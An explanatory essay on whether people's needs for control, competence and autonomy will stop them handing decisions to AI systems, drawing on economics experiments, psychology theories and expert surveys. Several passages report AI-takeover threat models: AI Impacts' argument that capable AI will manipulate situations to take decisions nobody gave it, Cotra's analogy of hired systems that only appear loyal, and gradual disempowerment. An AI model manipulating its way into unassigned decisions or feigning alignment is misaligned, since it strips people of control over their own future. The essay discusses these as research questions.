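# Do human psychological needs limit how far decisions are handed to machines?

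## What does the question ask, and which needs are meant?

People have always let others decide for them. Patients follow their doctors' advice, savers let fund managers choose their shares, and in many households one person picks the electricity supplier for everyone. Delegation means letting another person or a machine make a choice that one could have made oneself. For decades people have also delegated to software, which picks their route to work and filters their email. As artificial intelligence (AI) systems take on longer and more varied work, the question arises of where this delegation will stop. The extreme case is full handover, in which machines make nearly all consequential decisions and people can no longer, in practice, take back the power to make them.

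Some people expect human psychology to keep societies well short of handing every decision to machines. People want mastery, control and the chance to become what they are capable of being, and it is hard to see how somebody who decides nothing could have any of these. Others think the same wishes lead people to hand over more decisions, because a capable machine gives its owner more power, more free time or relief from hard choices.

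The plainest case for expecting full handover comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, concerns existential risk ("x-risk"), a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. They start with the example of cars, where human control may soon become a disadvantage, and rare, and suggest that the same may happen wherever people now use judgement. They argue that AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions, so most decisions will probably go to them wherever competence matters. The systems could be superior because they think better, but being cheaper or faster might be enough. They will also often be able to take decisions that nobody meant to give them, because better decision-making lets them manipulate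 situations. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future, and a future outside human control will be bad by human values.

AI Impacts records one main counterargument, that people who own software far more capable than themselves don't generally seem to lose power by it, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. Those who appeal to psychological needs reply differently. They accept that machines may well become the better deciders, but deny that people will therefore hand decisions over, because competence is only one of the things people look for when they settle who decides. People who enjoy crosswords, for example, don't pass them to a program that would finish faster. This reply covers only the decisions that people give away, and human needs are no obstacle to a machine that can take decisions nobody gave it.

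### Two arguments from the same needs

The argument that needs restrain delegation runs roughly as follows.

1. People have a lasting need to be effective, to direct their own lives and to grow.
2. Making decisions meets this need, and handing them to a machine leaves it unmet.
3. People notice the loss and act on it, keeping decisions for themselves even where a machine would decide better.
4. Markets, laws and institutions let people keep the decisions that they want to keep.
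5. So societies will stop well short of full handover, however capable machines become.

The argument that needs promote delegation shares the first premise and little else.

1. People have a lasting need to be effective, to direct their own lives and to grow.
2. What meets this need is mostly results, such as wealth, reach, finished projects and time for the things one cares about.
3. A machine that decides better than its owner produces more of these results, and it also takes over choices that the owner finds painful.
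4. So anyone with these needs has a reason to delegate, and the reason gets stronger as machines improve.
5. Each handover is small and leaves the owner feeling more capable, so the needs themselves supply no stopping point.
6. So the needs speed up the movement towards full handover.

The arguments differ on whether people value the act of deciding or its results. A machine that decides better than they do would satisfy them only if they value the results. Experimenters can partly test which of these individuals want, for example by measuring the control premium, the expected gain a person gives up to make the decision themselves.

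People don't always act on what they want. Many sincerely want to cook more but still order in. Even people who want to make their own decisions, and do so when left alone, might not be able to continue, since a firm whose managers insist on making every choice can lose to a firm whose managers don't. Writers on gradual disempowerment describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as machines replace human participation, which can happen without anyone wanting it. The argument that psychological needs limit delegation therefore holds only if individuals want to make decisions, act on that desire, and can keep doing so in a society under competition. Evidence for one of these conditions is often quoted as if it settled the others.

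Both arguments might also be right about different decisions. For example, a person can insist on choosing whom to marry and still be happy to hand over every decision about their pension.

### A ladder of delegation

Delegation comes in degrees, and some of the disagreement arises because people have different degrees in mind. For example, a couple with two salaries, a mortgage and some savings might use an AI system to help with their money.

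At the lowest level of delegation, the system gives advice. It reviews the couple's accounts and tells them that their savings would earn more at another bank. They decide whether to switch, and make any transfer themselves. At the next level, execution with approval, the system finds the account and fills in the forms, then waits for one of them to approve the transfer. With execution subject to a veto, it notifies them on Monday that it will move the money on Thursday unless one of them objects.

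The highest level is full handover, here on the scale of one household. The system moves a couple's savings, refinances their mortgage, changes their insurer and sets their monthly spending limit. Even if no law forbade it, the couple could not in practice take the job back, because they no longer know which accounts exist, the lender's software deals only with other software, and cancelling one contract would set off penalties in several more.

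Moving from approval to veto changes what happens when the couple does nothing. If they ignore their finances for a month, no money moves under approval, but under a veto every transfer goes through as the system proposed. The couple can stop any given transfer in both cases, but because people often neglect their finances, they could have much less influence over the outcome under a veto.

Engineers use finer scales. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that does the whole job and tells the human only if it decides to. Four levels are enough here to separate the things people tend to confuse. For example, someone who says "I'd never let a machine run my finances" is probably thinking of the top level, and may already be using a machine at the third.

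### Formal and real authority

The couple in the veto case still have the last word, yet it seems odd to say they run their finances. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish between two kinds of authority that help describe this case. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, including the right to overrule. Real authority is actual influence over what gets decided, and it tends to go to whoever has the information and the initiative.

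Their model describes a boss and a subordinate, but it applies fairly directly to the couple and their software. There are several options, some so bad that nobody would choose without knowing what they are worth. By putting in effort, the couple learns this with probability *E*, and the software learns it with probability *e*. The couple's best option is worth *B* to them. The software's favourite option is worth *B* to them with probability α and nothing otherwise, so α measures how well the software's aims fit the couple's.

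The couple holds formal authority throughout. If they know the options, they pick their own favourite. If they don't, and the software does, they accept its proposal, since that beats doing nothing. Their expected gain, before subtracting the cost of their effort, is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose the couple looks into things properly one time in ten (*E* = 0.1) and the software does so nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9). Although the couple always has the full right to decide, their own judgement then settles 10% of the decisions, the software's proposal settles 81%, and nothing happens in the remaining 9%.

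The problem gets worse when we consider how hard the couple will try. The gain from a little more effort in studying the options is the derivative of that expression with respect to *E*, which is *B*(1 − α*e*). With no software (*e* = 0), the gain is *B*. With software that is right nine times in ten and shares their aims nine times in ten, it is 0.19*B*, about a fifth as much. The better the software and the closer its aims to theirs, the less reason they have to study the options. They lose real authority because they sensibly stop doing so, even though nobody has taken it from them.

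In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss sometimes gives up formal authority on purpose, because a subordinate who cannot be overruled has more reason to gather information. This may not carry over to software, which presumably needs no such incentive. If so, its owner loses little by keeping the formal right to decide, even as real authority passes to the software, and we would expect many people to keep the power to override their machines.

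The model also assumes that everybody knows α, which may be the hardest thing to know in practice. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk whom AI Impacts quotes, compares humans training systems much smarter than themselves to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has full formal authority, but he cannot tell from interviews, work trials and references which applicants have his interests at heart and which only appear to.

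The restraining argument could be true of formal authority but false of real authority, even within the same household. When people tell a pollster that they want the final say, they are expressing a wish for formal authority. It's an open question how much they would mind losing real authority.

### Which needs?

"Psychological needs" covers several theories, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

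The modern idea that people need to be effective goes back to Robert White's *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959). Psychologists of the time explained most behaviour by drives such as hunger, which subside once satisfied. White gathered findings that fitted this explanation badly, such as monkeys working at mechanical puzzles for no reward, rats exploring empty mazes, and well-fed infants repeatedly banging and dropping things. He proposed an "effectance" motive, an urge to have effects on one's surroundings, whose reward is a feeling of efficacy. He called the ability that grows out of it competence, which is what later writers usually mean by mastery. White's motive fits the restraining argument quite well, since the feeling comes from one's own activity. But he was not writing about people who act through machines, and his theory doesn't settle whether someone who gives an order and watches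 a large effect follow also gets that feeling.

Abraham Maslow took the term self-actualisation from the neurologist Kurt Goldstein and used it to mean the wish to become all that one is capable of being. *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) places it last in an order of five needs: bodily needs, safety, love, esteem (which includes the wish for mastery and independence) and self-actualisation. A higher need generally becomes prominent once the lower ones are mostly satisfied. If that were right, it would strongly support the view that psychological needs limit how far decisions are handed to machines, because machines that fed and protected everybody would make people want self-actualisation more, and so presumably make them less willing to hand over their lives.

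The evidence for the ordering is weak, however. *Maslow Reconsidered* (1976), by Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell, reviewed the studies then available and found little support either for five distinct groups of needs or for the claim that satisfying one group brings on the next. *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), by Louis Tay and Ed Diener, used survey data from 123 countries. It found that meeting needs of the kind Maslow described went with higher well-being nearly everywhere, but that the order in which people met them made little difference to how much each one contributed. People may well wish for self-actualisation, but Maslow's hierarchy does not justify predicting that this wish will grow as machines meet their other needs.

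David McClelland studied the need for power, which the optimists mention less often. In *Power: The Inner Experience* (1975), he described it as a wish to have an impact on other people, to influence or control them. He measured it from the stories people made up about ambiguous pictures, and people differ a lot in how much of it they have. In *Power Is the Great Motivator* (1976), he and David Burnham reported that the better managers in large American companies tended to score high on it. Someone with a strong need for power has a use for a machine that decides well, and if McClelland and Burnham were right, such people are fairly likely to choose what an organisation automates.

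The theory with the most research behind it today is self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have developed since the 1970s and set out in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (2000). Its three basic needs are competence, relatedness (close ties with others) and autonomy. Deci and Ryan use "autonomy" to mean acting from motives one endorses. Its opposite is pressure, whether from other people or from one's own guilt, so a person can rely on somebody else and still be autonomous. Most of the confusion about these needs arises because "autonomy" in ordinary speech means managing alone.

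A person can therefore delegate autonomously. Two people might both let software run their savings. One has thought about it, dislikes the work and would rather spend Sunday with her children. The other gave in because his bank closed its branches and now offers nothing else. They have delegated the same decisions, but only the second has lost autonomy. Conversely, a man who does all his own accounts because he would be ashamed to let anyone else handle them makes every decision but has little autonomy. Valery Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), with participants in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. In all four countries, people who endorsed the customs they followed reported higher well-being, including when those customs were collectivist and involved a lot of deference to others.

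So the need for autonomy is a reason against delegation that people have not agreed to, but not against all delegation. The need for competence is a better reason for restraint, since people who never make financial decisions will not get better at making them. But the theory does not tie competence to money or to any other particular kind of decision, so a keen climber who leaves all her financial decisions to a machine might still meet that need through climbing.

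Having a need in this sense also doesn't guarantee the behaviour that the restraining argument depends on. Deci and Ryan define a need as a nutrient, something people must have to do well. People can lack a nutrient without feeling any appetite for it, as many do with vitamin D. Kennon Sheldon and Alexander Gunz, in *Psychological Needs as Basic Motives, Not Just Experiential Requirements* (2009), did find that people whose needs went unmet reported wanting the missing experiences more. This gives the restraining argument a little support, but someone who wants more competence may still let a machine do their taxes.

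### Controlling the outcome and taking part

The word "control" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity is probably the most important one for what follows. In their study of legal disputes, *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning the chance to present one's own case. In their experiments, people tended to prefer procedures in which a third party gave the verdict and the disputants controlled the presentation of their cases. They were content to give up the decision as long as they kept a part in how it was made.

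The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a related distinction in his Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), between effective power, where things turn out as a person would choose, and procedural control, where the person makes the decisions directly. A person can have either without the other. One partner in the household might want the mortgage paid off by the time she is sixty and not care who arranges it. The other likes to go over the figures every January, and would miss doing so even if it never changed what the software did.

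Someone who wants a good mortgage has more reason to delegate the choice as machines improve, especially if she cares a lot about the outcome. Someone who wants to take part in the decision has a reason not to delegate it, even if he gets a somewhat worse mortgage. His wish is therefore more likely to limit delegation, but it is also easier to satisfy without giving him any real influence. A designer could do so with a pleasant annual review that changes nothing.

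### What experts expected in 2022

*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina. They asked people who work on or write about technology, among others, how much control humans would retain. The survey ran online from June 29 to August 8, 2022, before the present generation of AI systems existed. Invitations were emailed to more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public, who could pass the link on. In all, 540 people responded, and 342 of them explained their answer in writing. Of those who gave their location, 73% were in North America. The respondents chose themselves, so the percentages describe only them.

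Respondents had to say whether, by 2035, the design of AI-driven machines and software would let people "easily be in control" of most of the technology-aided decisions that matter to their lives. Most (56%) said no, and 44% said yes. Because the question was about design and easy control, someone who expected people to keep control with a struggle might well have answered no. Pew describes the 44% in its account of the method as people who "hope or expect" human control, which combines a wish with a forecast.

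Those who answered no gave three main kinds of reason. The first is that powerful companies and governments have little incentive to give users control. The second is that the systems are too complex, costly and fast-changing for most users to assert themselves. The third is that people like convenience, and most have not taken up the control they have been offered over their tools. Paul Jones, an information scientist whom Pew Research Center quotes, pointed out that people can override a search engine's defaults but mostly don't, which he attributed to a general tendency to take the path of least effort. Only the third reason concerns what people want, since the first two could hold even if people wanted to make every decision themselves.

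Many on the yes side expected regulation, design ethics and digital literacy to catch up, as they think these usually have. Others trusted the market to protect human agency because customers would demand it. A third group expected both more and less agency, depending on the system and who owns it. Psychological needs came up less often than one might expect. In Anderson and Rainie's collection, Anthony Patt, a professor of policy at ETH Zürich, argued that agency over one's life matters so much to life satisfaction that "we will figure out a way to hold onto this agency". He moved straight from a need to a social outcome, without explaining what people will do or what competition will allow. Jenny Davis, a sociologist at the Australian National University, did offer a mechanism. She thought the public would resist losing human decision-making, as would the high-status professionals who now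 make the decisions, so she expected human control to last in medicine and sentencing but not in résumé sorting.

A telecommunications policy expert argued that people want the option of control, so products that offer it will win in the market, as when automatic gearboxes acquired a manual override. The same respondent noted that drivers usually cannot switch off anti-lock brakes. The gearbox is a fair example of demand for formal authority, but it is little evidence about real authority, since a driver may pay for the override and never use it. Peter Rothman, a lecturer in futurology, described a case that goes against the market argument. He said that satellite navigation weakens people's own sense of direction and that a better design might avoid this, but that no such product has appeared because users are satisfied with what they have.

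Several respondents predicted which decisions people would keep for themselves. Pew Research Center reports that Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at SRI International, could imagine people delegating many investment decisions, especially simple ones, but not an AI system "ever deciding which house you should buy". Chris Labash of Carnegie Mellon University expected people to hand over many important decisions willingly but still choose which ones to hand over. Sam Lehman-Wilzig of Bar-Ilan University distinguished between private life and public policy. He thought people would have AI partners fitted to their own values in private life, but would happily let AI run public policy once it seemed no more biased than human policymakers, much as people in the past left large matters to God, a monarch or experts. If he is right, psychological needs would limit the handover of private decisions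 but would not prevent a full handover of public policy.

Others doubted that the right to overrule would be worth much. Micah Altman, a social scientist at MIT, expected people to remain "in the loop" for the most prominent decisions, perhaps with final authority, but to get nearly all their information about the case from automated analyses and scores. These "nominal decision-makers" could do little except catch the most obvious anomalies. This applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to courts and banks. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on digital learning, wrote that people will of course be able to override a thermostat, and will still make the final choice of groceries and holidays, but from menus and at prices set by somebody else's AI. These arrangements may satisfy people who want to take part in the process, but they give those who care about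 outcomes less reason to be pleased.

The respondents answered some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it would be unwise to rely on their answers as a forecast. Elon's researchers have since asked again, with different questions. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports answers from 386 experts, again a nonrandom sample, collected between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 56% said that once AI is significantly more advanced, it will influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and another 24% said nearly half. The match with the 56% of 2022 is a coincidence, since "influence" is a far lower bar than control. These experts worried most about the loss of human agency. Yet many of them also wrote that most people will passively accept the influence of AI systems, which,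 if true, would weaken the premise that people notice the loss and act on it.

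## Do people value deciding for its own sake, and at what price?

People may turn down a machine's help because they think they know better or suspect that it serves somebody else. These reasons are instrumental, since the person keeps the decision in the hope of a better result, and they no longer apply once the machine is clearly better and clearly on the person's side. The argument that psychological needs limit delegation therefore requires that people also value deciding intrinsically, even when it leaves them with a worse result. Both kinds of value lead people to refuse help, so we can't distinguish them by counting refusals.

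### How to price a decision right

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) separated the value people place on deciding for its own sake from the value they place on the outcome. They ran a laboratory experiment in Zurich, mostly with students. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and may pass it to another, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and chooses a number from 0 to 100, called "effort". One version usually pays the principal a little more, and the other usually pays the agent a little more. The effort number sets the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and higher numbers cost more points.

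The principal states the minimum effort by the agent at which she would delegate the decision. The agent chooses his effort without knowing this minimum. If his effort is at least that high, he runs the project, and otherwise she does. Setting the minimum too high or too low can only hurt her, so it should be the effort at which she values keeping and delegating the decision equally.

In one of the ten games, success pays the principal 220 points under her favourite version and 190 under the agent's, while failure pays 100. If she decides herself and cares only about her average winnings, her best effort is 60, which costs her 36 points and leaves an average of 136. If the agent runs the project with an effort of 40, he bears the cost, and she has a 40% chance of 190 points and otherwise gets 100, which also averages 136. A principal who only wants money will therefore ask for an effort of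 40. If she asks for 60 instead, she indicates that the agent's decision at that effort is no better for her than her own. But it would bring her 154 points on average, compared with 136 from her own decision, so she appears to be paying 18 points to decide.

She might also just dislike the risks in one of the two gambles, or care what the agent earns. The second part of the experiment deals with this. Bartling and colleagues turned her two prospects into plain lotteries with the same chances and the same payments to her and to another participant. They then asked for the smallest sure sum she would accept in place of each lottery, which economists call its certainty equivalent. A randomly drawn offer settled whether she got a sure sum or played the lottery, so it paid her to answer truthfully. She priced 20 such lotteries in random order, and nobody told her that they came from her own earlier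 choices. Her feelings about risk and about other people's pay count in both parts, but only the first part contains a decision right. Since she was indifferent there,

price of the control lottery + value of deciding = price of the delegation lottery.

Any gap between the two prices is her control premium. The 69 principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher on average, with 83% of them having a positive premium and 16% a negative one. When the experimenters doubled all the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled too. The gap in average winnings, the measure used in the 18-point example, was smaller, at 7.1%.

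Bartling and colleagues checked several other explanations for the premium. Some people believe they are luckier when they act themselves, which would make deciding seem more useful than it is. But when principals could pay to roll the dice themselves, 91% offered nothing. The premium was also unrelated to how much a person disliked losses.

The premium was larger when the interests of principal and agent were closer together. Making software share its owner's aims removes a practical reason for the owner to keep decisions, but the owner might still want to make them. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people feel more comfortable making a decision that also suits somebody else. If that is the explanation, the result may not carry over to software, which presumably has no interests of its own.

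In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a simpler method. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately stated how likely they thought each was to succeed. They bet on themselves in 64.9% of the choices, although by their own estimates this would have made them the most money in 56.4%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

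These averages include many people who paid nothing to keep control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in a draft of *The Control Premium*, looked at each participant's cutoff, the disadvantage they would accept before betting on their partner instead. The most common cutoff was zero. Only 26 of the 83 participants who could keep control at a cost ever did so, and 15 people gave up control at a cost at least once. People often favoured themselves when their own and their partner's chances of success were within ten percentage points of each other, but nearly everyone took the better bet when the gap was more than 20 points.

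### When the delegate is an algorithm

The delegates in those experiments were people, but *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used algorithms. The researchers recruited 54 people through University College London and analysed data from the 50 who finished. Participants began with 120 trials in which they chose between two coloured shapes. In one block, the right shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing. In the other, the right shape lost nothing and the wrong one lost £10. The researchers asked participants to work out whether anything made some shapes better than others, but outcomes were random. Everybody was therefore right half the time and could expect to win £5 a trial in the first block and lose £5 a trial in the second.

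After that, each trial offered a new "artificial advisor", which participants knew was an algorithm, and showed its success rate and fee. Participants could choose a shape themselves or leave the choice to the algorithm, and either way they didn't learn the outcome. The researchers arranged the offers so that delegating was the better bet in exactly half the trials.

Someone who only wanted money would have delegated in 50% of trials. Participants delegated in 28.6% of trials in the gain block and 29.3% in the loss block. Nearly all their mistakes were failures to delegate. In trials where delegating paid more, they kept the choice 47% of the time in the gain block and 48% in the loss block, but where it didn't, they delegated only about 5% of the time. These mistakes cost them about 70p a trial on average.

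Overconfidence explains some of participants' reluctance to delegate, since they thought they were right 56.7% of the time. But even by their own estimates of their accuracy, they failed to delegate in 42% to 44% of the trials where they should have. In the gain block, the adviser's offer had to be worth £8.15, which is £3.15 more than the participant's own choice, before the average participant was as likely to delegate as not. Allowing for overconfidence reduces this premium to £2.50.

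Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no sign that people were more willing to delegate when there was only a loss to avoid, even though delegating would give them someone else to blame for it. The premium in the loss block was £4.18, or £3.53 after the same correction, and was not significantly different from the premium for gains.

They also think participants knew what they were paying. When asked how well they had delegated, participants were right on average. Individual answers matched actual performance less closely, with correlations of 0.27 for gains and 0.38 for losses, so a fair number probably had only a vague idea. Boredom may also explain part of the premium. A participant who delegated every trial would have spent half the session watching a screen showing that the adviser was choosing, and some people may have paid to have something to do. That could matter outside the laboratory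 too, if machines leave people with little to decide.

### The break-even point

A hypothetical example shows what such premiums imply for better machines. Suppose a person makes the right choice 50% of the time, and every right choice pays the same. A machine offers to choose for her for free. If she values deciding at 16.7% of what her own decision is worth, she values her own 50% chance as much as a chance of about 58% with the machine (50 × 1.167). She therefore refuses a machine that is right 55% of the time, although she would win more often with it, and accepts one that is right 60% of the time. In general, if she succeeds with probability *h* and her premium is a share *p* of her own decision's value, she delegates when the machine's probability of success is above *h*(1 + *p*).

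The threshold depends heavily on which premium one uses. The 16.7% compares certainty equivalents, but the example is about average winnings, for which Bartling and colleagues found a gap of 7.1%. That gap puts the break-even near 54%, so people would hand the decision even to the machine that is right 55% of the time. The premium that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured implies a far higher threshold. If people want an offer worth £8.15 out of a possible £10, a free algorithm has to be right about 82% of the time. These estimates range so widely that using any of them to predict when people will let a machine choose their mortgage would be rash.

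But all three thresholds are below 100%, which matters more in the long run. When the machine's success rate rises from 60% to 90%, a person who keeps the decision gives up 40 percentage points of success instead of 10, while the premium in the example stays at about eight. So a premium of this kind delays delegation but usually won't prevent it if the machine keeps improving. The premium grows with the stakes, but that doesn't change this conclusion, because the machine's advantage is also worth more at higher stakes.

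People who are already very good at a task are an exception. At a premium of 16.7%, a person who succeeds 90% of the time would want a machine that succeeds 105% of the time. Once a person's own success rate is above about 86%, no machine can be accurate enough to make up for the premium. It would need some other advantage, such as lower cost or saved time, which machines often have.

People might also give up more money to make their own decisions if they were richer. A rich person may accept losing £1,000 a year for the pleasure of choosing her own shares, and if machines make most people rich, most people could afford to do the same. The experiments doubled some small payments but didn't make anyone rich, so they can't rule this out.

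A refusal to give up decisions, whatever the gain, would block delegation however good machines became. There are few signs of such a refusal in the data from Zurich. Principals could demand an effort of 100 from the agent, which meant delegating only if success was certain, and they did so in 1.9% of cases. In 15.8% of cases they asked for an effort of 1, which meant handing over the decision to practically anybody.

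The results with algorithms make such refusals more plausible. In the loss block, participants' estimated indifference points had a standard deviation of £7.23. That is too large for all of them to lie between −£10 and £0, the widest range that varying an adviser's success rate could produce before its fee. So some participants would probably have refused even a perfect, free algorithm, although these estimates are extrapolated from a fitted curve.

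People are unlikely to hold decisions about money and coloured shapes sacred. Someone might sell the right to choose a lottery for 50p but refuse to sell the right to choose a husband at any price. In surveys, people name decisions they would keep from AI agents.

The experiments also made people give up a decision completely or not at all. Participants in London could not see the algorithm's choice and then overrule it. Someone who would gladly have followed the algorithm but wanted the final say had to keep the whole decision, and was counted as unwilling to delegate. Part of the measured premium may therefore be the price of formal authority, which the owner of a real machine can often keep at almost no cost.

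### What people are paying for

People may mainly dislike being subject to another person's will. If so, the premium they place on deciding should disappear when software replaces the human agent, and it would not slow delegation to machines. If they instead like carrying out their own decisions, it makes little difference whether a person or software would otherwise decide.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested this in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* by repeating the Zurich experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. The first was a person, as before. The second was a computer program (a "bot") that acted on nobody's behalf. The third was a bot that made decisions for a person, who could only wait and collect the payment.

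They distinguished three motives. Independence is the wish not to be affected by another person's decision. Power is the wish to affect another person's pay or to decide for them. Self-reliance is the wish to implement one's own decision. With the lone bot, only self-reliance can apply, because no other person is involved. Adding the passive person introduces power, and letting that person decide introduces independence. The differences between the premiums therefore give a price for each motive. Among 274 principals, the prices in experimental points were as follows.

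| Motive | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Only self-reliance differs from zero at the 5% level. People would pay to keep a decision from a bot, but they didn't pay reliably more to keep it from a person. This supports the argument that psychological needs restrain delegation to machines, since the premium doesn't depend on having a human rival. The bot set its effort at random, and the principals knew this. But each principal named the effort at which she would delegate, so her answer shouldn't depend on how well she expected the bot to do.

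Ferreira and colleagues report that an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017), which had a different design, found that independence did matter, unlike theirs. Both experiments found that power did not, which may surprise readers of McClelland. But a student who sets the pay of an anonymous stranger for a few minutes doesn't have much power to enjoy. Ferreira and colleagues warn that people may still value power for the status and recognition that come with it. Their laboratory offered neither, whereas a chief executive deciding what to automate may have both at stake.

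Self-reliance resembles White's effectance motive, and as with that motive, it is unclear whether giving instructions to a machine would satisfy it. We can't learn this from these experiments, because participants who delegated had no further say.

The premium seems to depend less on culture than one might expect. It was positive in both France and Japan for all three kinds of agent, averaging between 13% and 25%, and the Swiss figure for a human agent falls between the French and Japanese ones. Individuals differ much more. In Zurich, the standard deviation was 15.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the average premium. However, the participants in France and Japan were all students, so the evidence of similarity across countries comes from a narrow group of people.

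### Teams that agree and teams that don't

Companies and governments make many important decisions in groups. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the Zurich experiment in Cologne with both individuals and pairs as principals. The 60 individuals had an average premium of 17.0%, almost exactly the original figure. The 30 pairs, who had to agree on every answer and could discuss it in an online chat, averaged 17.6%, so deciding as a team appeared to make little difference to the average.

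Afterwards the researchers asked each team member whether they had felt excluded from the decisions or had given up at some point. In 21 teams, both members answered no to both questions. The premium in these teams was 8.6%, and in four of the ten games it was not significantly different from zero. In the other nine teams, at least one member said yes, and the premium was 38.7%.

If this is right, a committee that works well may give decisions away for little in return, while one that quarrels holds on to them. That would be a problem for anyone who relies on well-run organisations to preserve human judgement. But nine teams are very few, and Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), summarising the published version, call this part of the analysis exploratory. It's also unclear what causes what. Quarrelling might make people hold on to decisions, or two people who both badly want to decide might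 be more likely to quarrel. Members of the unhappy teams also talked less before answering, so they may have considered their prices less carefully.

### From the laboratory to the air conditioner

Some electricity companies already pay households for the right to switch off their air conditioners or water heaters when the grid is under strain, an arrangement called "direct load control". *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) cites a 2016 review of 32 such programmes by E Source, a consulting firm. On average, 9.4% of households took part, with a range from 0.3% to 30.4%. A dislike of giving up control could explain low participation, but so could distrust of the electricity company or people never opening the letter.

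Korting therefore built a laboratory version that removed distrust and conflicts of interest. Participants earned a dollar for each word they found in a grid. They had 30 seconds and could pay for 30 more. She then offered them gambles in which they might lose the option to buy the extra time, much as a household might lose its air conditioning on a hot afternoon, and asked what fixed fee they would accept instead. The fees they named exceeded what the option was worth to them by an average of between 9% and 32%, and 76% of participants had a positive premium. Nobody else took over the decision, so losing the option seems to have been enough to produce the premium.

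The premium rose almost in proportion to the probability of losing control. This fits the idea that people put a fairly sensible price on control, but it also means they would accept a small risk of losing it for little money. A company that asks to take over on one afternoon in a hundred would have to pay them very little. If people price each such request separately, their liking for control won't do much to stop a long series of small handovers.

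The stakes in all these experiments were small. Bartling and colleagues paid participants an average of 75 Swiss francs for two or three hours of tasks that nobody had cared about before arriving. If the premium stayed the same proportion of the stakes at any scale, a saver with a £300,000 pension would give up about £50,000 to manage it herself. Some might, but many savers with pensions of that size pay somebody else to make the decisions.

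## Which decisions do people keep from machines today?

Laboratory tasks leave out most of what people care about, such as their health, their work and what they write to their friends. So researchers have asked people what they would hand over to machines in everyday life.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey ran between April and July 2026 and covered 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen task from every area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. Respondents said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

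They wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of ratings and none of it in 16.0%. In between, they chose "a little" in 17.7%, "a moderate amount" in 25.6% and "a lot" in 25.8%. The averages below are on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (the entire task).

| Area of life | One of its five tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
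| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Working out what symptoms mean | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

People are more divided over personal finance than its average rating suggests. Respondents wanted to hand over the entire task in 17.0% of personal finance ratings and none of it in 18.7%. Both shares are higher than those for all areas combined.

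Refusal was highest for mental health, at 31.8%, but some of these tasks hardly make sense to delegate. People keep a journal to work through their feelings, for example, and they can't do that if a machine writes it. They will probably go on doing such tasks themselves however good machines become, but the reason has little to do with who decides. The high refusal rate therefore doesn't necessarily show that people guard their most personal decisions.

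Respondents seem to have read other questions more loosely. A machine can't learn Spanish for someone either, yet learning had the lowest refusal rate of any area, at 9.7%. One respondent wanted a system that would adapt to their level and track their progress, as a tutor would. A high rating can therefore mean that a respondent wants a lot of help with a task, rather than wanting a machine to do it for them.

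Many of the tasks are also chores more than decisions. For example, few people would miss the choices involved in tracking a lost suitcase. These ratings therefore don't test Raymond Perrault's expectation, in the 2022 Pew and Elon survey, that people won't let an AI system decide which house they buy.

### Trust counts for more than fulfilment

Wheeler and colleagues then used a regression to see which attitudes went with wanting more automation. The regression compares ratings that are alike in other respects, such as the area of life and the respondent's age, income and politics.

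Trust in the AI agent had the strongest link to how much automation respondents preferred. Each extra step on a five-point trust scale went with 0.473 points more automation. Respondents also rated how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI did the task, and each extra step of worry went with 0.077 points less automation. Both links are statistically clear, but the difference in preferred automation between "not at all worried" and "extremely worried" is only about 0.31 points, less than the difference for one step of trust.

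People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated (0.164 points), as did those who expected to save money. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference after the researchers controlled for the other factors, and neither did how much a task's results affected the respondent's long-term well-being or identity.

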